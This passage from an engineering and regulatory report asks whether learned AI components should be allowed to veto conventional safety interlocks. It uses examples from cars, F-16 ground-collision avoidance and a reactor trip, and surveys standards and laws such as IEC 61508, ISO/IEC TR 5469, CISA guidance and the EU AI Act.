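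Simple emergency braking leaves more hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at junctions. Some of these systems themselves use learned perception, so a designer who wants an independent measurement has to check whether a given system does.

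### Restricting where the system operates

Another option is to change the job so that a simple rule can cover its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing a road. It would no longer need sophisticated perception to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, because a fence should keep both off the track.

Most vehicles can't have their own track, but companies can restrict them to certain roads and weather. The vehicle must then detect whether it is within those limits. Satellite positioning can show that a car is on a freeway, but the National Academies point out that a learned component used to check for fog will make errors too.

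Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while on a highway a camera with conventional software could look further ahead and reduce speed early. The system must also select the right guard, which they think may be simple enough to do without machine learning. They give no test results.

### Driving more slowly

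Neither radar nor lidar can detect a child hidden behind a van. Once the child steps out, the outcome depends mostly on the car's speed. The table uses the same delay and braking as before and assumes that the car detects the child immediately, 15 m ahead.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 18.4 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 26 m | 11.6 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 13 m | Car stops in time |

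At 20 m/s, the car uses 10 of the 15 metres before its brakes act. Halving the speed prevents the collision without any prediction about the child. If a map sets the lower speed, for example as a fixed limit beside parked cars on a residential street, no learned judgement can raise it.

The car can also slow down when its uncertainty is high. In an example from the National Academies, the vision system can't identify an object 100 m ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, and at night it could brighten its headlights. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a graded version for learned controllers. Rising uncertainty would first tighten the operating limits, then block individual actions, and finally hand control to a simple controller. These measures help when the learned component's uncertainty rises with its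 errors, but a component that is confidently wrong won't trigger any of them.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from a system in service comes from the F-16. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

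The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can protect an unconscious pilot without detecting that the pilot is unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that path is about to enter a buffer around the terrain, the system takes control and carries out the manoeuvre. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, the pilot is the advanced controller and the pull-up is the simple one.

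Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force has used the system since 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

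These counts come from a company that developed the system, but a save like the one in 2016 is hard to dispute. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If the remaining 2% were treated as a probability of failure on demand, it would fall in the SIL 1 band, making the system far less reliable than the reactor's trip. The system is still a great improvement for a pilot who would otherwise have no protection.

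This success doesn't carry over directly to cars. The system needs no learned perception because mountains stay where the map shows them. Pedestrians aren't on any map, so a car has to detect them as it drives.

### What the fixed rules cost

Fixed rules must be set for bad conditions. If the car's designers plan for a wet road with braking of only 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 43 to 77 m. The car must then use 77 m on dry days too, unless it can reliably measure the grip. For complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues note that a safe set calculated in advance may be much smaller than the true one. The machine can instead simulate its backup manoeuvre as it goes, as the F-16 system does. This allows it more freedom, but the further ahead it predicts, the more sensitive the predictions are to errors.

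False alarms are the other main drawback. In a car they cause phantom braking, which is hard braking for something that isn't there, and a driver behind may not react in time. If the rule checks the gap ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle in one check per million, the car will make a phantom stop about once every 28 hours of driving. Waiting for three detections in a row, much like the remedy proposed for the golf cart, would delay every real stop by 0.2 seconds, or 4 m at 20 m/s.

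Because of this problem, the F-16's designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Their system doesn't act during landing or refuelling in the air, for example, and pilots can override it or switch it off. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

To find out what counts as a false alarm, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it is too late to pull up. Alert pilots would normally have reacted by then, so the system rarely interferes with them.

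An aircraft also has no simple safe state to switch to. Hobbs and colleagues describe substitutes, such as a circle an aircraft can keep flying or an orbit where a spacecraft can wait. The backup must be able to reach one of these from wherever it takes over. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so someone still has to work out how to land it. Cars have a milder version of this problem, since stopping in the fast lane of a freeway creates a new hazard.

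### Should a learned detector be part of the safety function?

These methods cannot fully cover some hazards without learned perception. Engineers disagree about whether a learned detector should itself count as a safety function.

The case against starts from the limits of testing, which are even tighter for vehicles than for the reactor's checker. Airliners need fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Aviation avoids the need for such long tests by examining the design. If engineers are already 95% confident that the design contains no faults, n hours without failure are good evidence for about 10n more failure-free hours.

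Nobody can examine a neural network in this way, so a learned detector lacks that advantage. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would be close to the safety target for airliners. The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training discounts rare events.

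The argument for learned safety functions is that they could prevent deaths that simple interlocks can't. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and a simple radar rule can't recognise many of the hazards involved. Bloomfield and Rushby, who mostly favour conventional guards, acknowledge that better perception could detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly. If a simple rule recognises 300 of every 1,000 dangerous situations and a learned detector catches 90% of the other 700, leaving out the detector because it misses 10% would give up protection in 630 situations. The injury record of driverless cars so far also suggests that learned perception can do well on ordinary roads, even though nobody can prove it safe.

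Much of this disagreement disappears if the detector can only add braking (trip-only authority), because its misses then leave the car no worse off than before. The case against the detector is much stronger when a company uses it to justify removing another safeguard, such as the driver or a low speed limit. The detector's miss rate then matters as much as an interlock's PFD and is far harder to establish.

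Bloomfield and Rushby propose a compromise modelled on nuclear power stations, where a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act. In a car, a learned safety layer would sit between the driving system and a conventional emergency brake. If the driving system mistakes a solid object for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the learned layer might change lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. Engineers would claim only that the learned layer makes emergency stops rarer, and the safety case would rest on the conventional brake.

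This works for hazards that the conventional brake can detect in time, but not for the child behind the van, because the brake can't respond until the child is in the road. A driverless car passing the van at 20 m/s relies on its learned detector to anticipate the child, while one passing at 10 m/s can still stop if the child appears 15 m ahead.

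## What do standards and laws allow?

None of the standards and laws described here explicitly mentions letting a learned component veto an interlock. Several make such a veto very hard to justify, either by setting conditions that learned components can't currently meet or by requiring the interlock to be independent. Most of the detailed technical advice is voluntary, and the binding laws are less specific about design.

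### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted without changes. It is not binding, and it offers its classification scheme only as an example. The report was needed because most established safety standards don't cover AI, and a few forbid it.

The scheme rates each use of AI on two scales. The first, the usage level, describes the AI's role. The table applies it to the reactor.

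| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | Checker that cancels trips |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Checker that only marks a transmitter as suspect |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Coding agent that edits the trip's program |
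| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | Coding agent that edits a display of safety readings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Model that requests extra shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated so that it can't affect it | Model that forecasts energy use from data sent over a one-way link |

With veto authority, the checker belongs at level A1. Its designers might argue for A2 because its question sounds diagnostic, but A2 excludes automated decisions, and the scheme allows a different rating when a diagnostic is critical to safety.

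A model with trip-only authority fits level C, which covers AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. TR 5469 doesn't use the terms "veto" or "trip-only", so both placements are interpretations.

### Technology classes

The second scale is the technology class, which depends on how well developers can show that the AI has the properties a safety system needs:

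- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the AI under existing safety standards. This is most plausible when the model follows a known scientific relationship, such as a curve fitted to well-understood physics.
- **Class II:** Existing standards cover only part of the job, but developers can identify extra methods that cover the rest.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

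Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. The ordinary program code that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

At levels A1 to C, class I AI can follow existing standards, and class II AI needs additional requirements. For class III AI, the Bureau of Indian Standards lists no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class.

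The reactor's checker is probably class III if it has a veto, because its developers have no practical way to show that it is good enough. Taking away the veto moves it from A1 to C, but the entry for class III is the same at both levels. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a properly isolated trip-only model could not make the protection worse, if the company claims no risk reduction from the model. The pressure trip already meets the target alone, so the company then has to prove only that the model can't interfere with the trip.

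### What the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says

IEC 61508 isn't binding on its own. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new edition, describes IEC's publications as recommendations for international use. A contract or law can make the standard compulsory, and regulators often use it as a benchmark of good practice.

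The 2010 edition says very little about AI. Its software part rates techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). For AI used in fault correction, it makes no recommendation for or against at SIL 1 and rates the technique "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The reactor's trip is SIL 3, so this rating counts against the checker. Engineers can still use such a technique, but they should explain why in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement. An assessor would presumably ask how often the checker misses a real over-pressure, and the engineers have no good answer.

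A bigger obstacle is how a company justifies its claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD). Engineers generally can't quantify systematic failures, so IEC lets a company treat the target for a safety function as achieved if it has met all the standard's requirements. If the company adds a component to the trip that can't meet those requirements, it loses the basis for its claim about the whole trip, including the parts that haven't changed.

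### The third edition of IEC 61508

Voting on the final text of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group involved in revising the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

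The new edition uses the technology classes from TR 5469, but the drafts from February 2025 disagree about them:

| Class | Draft of Part 1 (general requirements) | Draft of Part 3 (software) |
|---|---|---|
| I | Covered | Covered |
| II | Covered, together with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Covered, with no added condition |
| III | Not listed as covered, but the hardware that runs it can have a SIL | Covered, with no added condition |

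Under the Part 1 wording, a company could get a SIL rating for the computer that runs a class III checker but not for the checker's judgement. The Part 3 wording looks broader, but it wouldn't permit the checker, because any component a standard covers has to meet its requirements, and class III consists of AI for which nobody knows how to do that. IEC also intends Part 3 to be used only with Part 1, so Part 1's narrower wording would probably apply.

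The final text may settle the disagreement. In its 2026 summary of Part 1, IEC still lists a clarification on AI among the main changes. AI was at the top of the list of changes in the draft of Part 3, but IEC doesn't mention it in its 2026 summary of that part. IEC may have rewritten the clause, or may no longer consider it a main change.

The extra requirements for class II weren't finished in spring 2026. Serbia's standards institute lists the third part of TS 22440, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April. If IEC publishes its new edition before TS 22440 is complete, developers of class II components will have to follow requirements that aren't final.

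The third edition also matters for AI that only helps to write safety software, because IEC has added an annex of requirements for the tools that developers use. In the draft definitions, IEC calls a check of a tool's output "direct" if it doesn't depend on any other software tool. If an AI coding agent adds a delay to the trip, an engineer who reads the new line against the specification is checking it directly. A review by a second AI tool is indirect, and both tools may miss the same error.

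### CISA's advice on language models

The firmest statement about language models comes from CISA and its partner agencies. Their December 2025 guidance, quoted earlier, warns that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. The guidance is voluntary.

CISA expects language models to work mainly on business networks, using data exported from the plant. It places smaller predictive models much closer to the equipment and notes that some modern controllers already run them for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state. For AI in general, the agencies advise limiting active control without a person in the loop. The reactor's checker isn't a language model, but giving it a veto that takes effect before anyone can review it still goes against this advice.

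The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control. They say plants should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of AI performance. This works well when a model has crashed or become measurably less accurate, but it doesn't help with a single confident error, such as the checker's "sensor fault, 0.98".

Where readings have to reach a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer, which the reactor's one-way link would provide.

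Equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, so a plant could acquire a learned component without deciding to. The agencies tell operators to use the contract to demand details of any AI features and control over switching them off. They also say suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data are suitable, and keep monitoring the component after the car goes on sale. They combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

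This approach doesn't rule out a learned component in a safety function, which makes sense for cars because some of their hazards have no simple interlock. It doesn't ban a veto either, but if a driving system can cancel emergency braking by sending an accelerator signal, its developers have to argue that the cancellations are safe. The quality of that argument depends heavily on who reviews it.

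### EU product law

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to carry out a safety function. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess these components rather than certify them themselves. The wording is unclear about whether a model counts as self-evolving if its developers trained it once and then froze it. The reactor's checker could be such a model.

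One of the Regulation's design rules comes close to addressing vetoes. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of each safety function, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This would forbid a learned model from raising a robot's speed limit while a person is nearby. Whether it would also forbid a model from muting a protective stop is less clear, because muting leaves the limit unchanged.

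The reactor vessel falls mainly under a different law, the Pressure Equipment Directive, which EU countries must apply through their own laws. The Directive requires safety devices such as pressure limiters to be independent of other functions, unless those functions can't affect the safety function. A checker that can cancel the trip clearly affects it. The company could argue that the checker is part of the safety device, but the checker would then have to be as reliable as the device's job requires. The Directive applies to equipment that a manufacturer places on the market, so national rules on plant safety matter more if the company adds a checker years later.

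### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding too, but its rules take effect in stages. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Both a checker with a veto and a model that can only request extra shutdowns fit this definition. The Act therefore treats them alike, although the veto makes the reactor's trip about 40 times as likely to fail when needed.

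The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes a safety component as high-risk in two main situations. The first is when the component belongs to a product that already needs independent assessment under certain EU laws, including those on machinery and pressure equipment. The second is when it helps run infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas or electricity. Cars are largely outside these rules because they have their own approval system.

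The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't require that the backup be able to overrule the AI, which matters most for an interlock.

The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for components in products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rules for components in products don't apply yet.

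### Nuclear power in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has no general ban on AI. It sets goals and leaves operators to show how their designs meet them. Binding site licence conditions allow an operator to run a plant only if suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms are properly connected and in good working order. An operator who wanted to let a learned model suppress a reactor trip would have to explain how the suppressed trip still meets that condition.

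The regulator also publishes guidance principles that its inspectors use to judge a design, and an operator needs a good reason to depart from them. Under this guidance, safety systems should avoid complexity, fail safe and reveal their own faults. A learned checker with a veto does badly on all three because it complicates a simple trip, and its worst error leaves the reactor running without triggering a fault alarm.

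### May a learned judgement cancel a conventional protection?

| Instrument | Is it binding? | May a learned judgement cancel the protection? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Possibly for classes I and II; no known way to justify it for class III |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Only if a contract or law requires it | Not recommended at SIL 2 to 4, but possible if the assessor agrees |
| IEC 61508, 2025 drafts | Not in force | Possibly for class II, with TS 22440; the drafts disagree on class III |
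| CISA's guidance | No | Advises against it for language models, and against active control by other AI without a person in the loop |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Possibly, if the developers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | Possibly, after independent assessment, but the machine may not change its safety limits in a hazardous way |
| Pressure Equipment Directive | Yes, through national law | Not if the checker is a separate function; otherwise it must be as reliable as the safety device needs to be |
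| AI Act | Yes, in stages | No specific rule |
| British nuclear regulation | Licence conditions are; the inspectors' principles are not | Only if the operator can justify it, against principles that favour simple systems |

Wherever the answer is "possibly", the company has to supply evidence, and some companies can collect it much faster than others. The reactor would need about 30,000 plant-years. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine whose learned safety function is in constant use, and wants to show that the function meets SIL 1, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. With the same 95% confidence, this takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years for one machine but about four months for 100 machines running day and night. Even this manufacturer would have to start with a conventional interlock that the learned component can't cancel, to protect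 people during those months.
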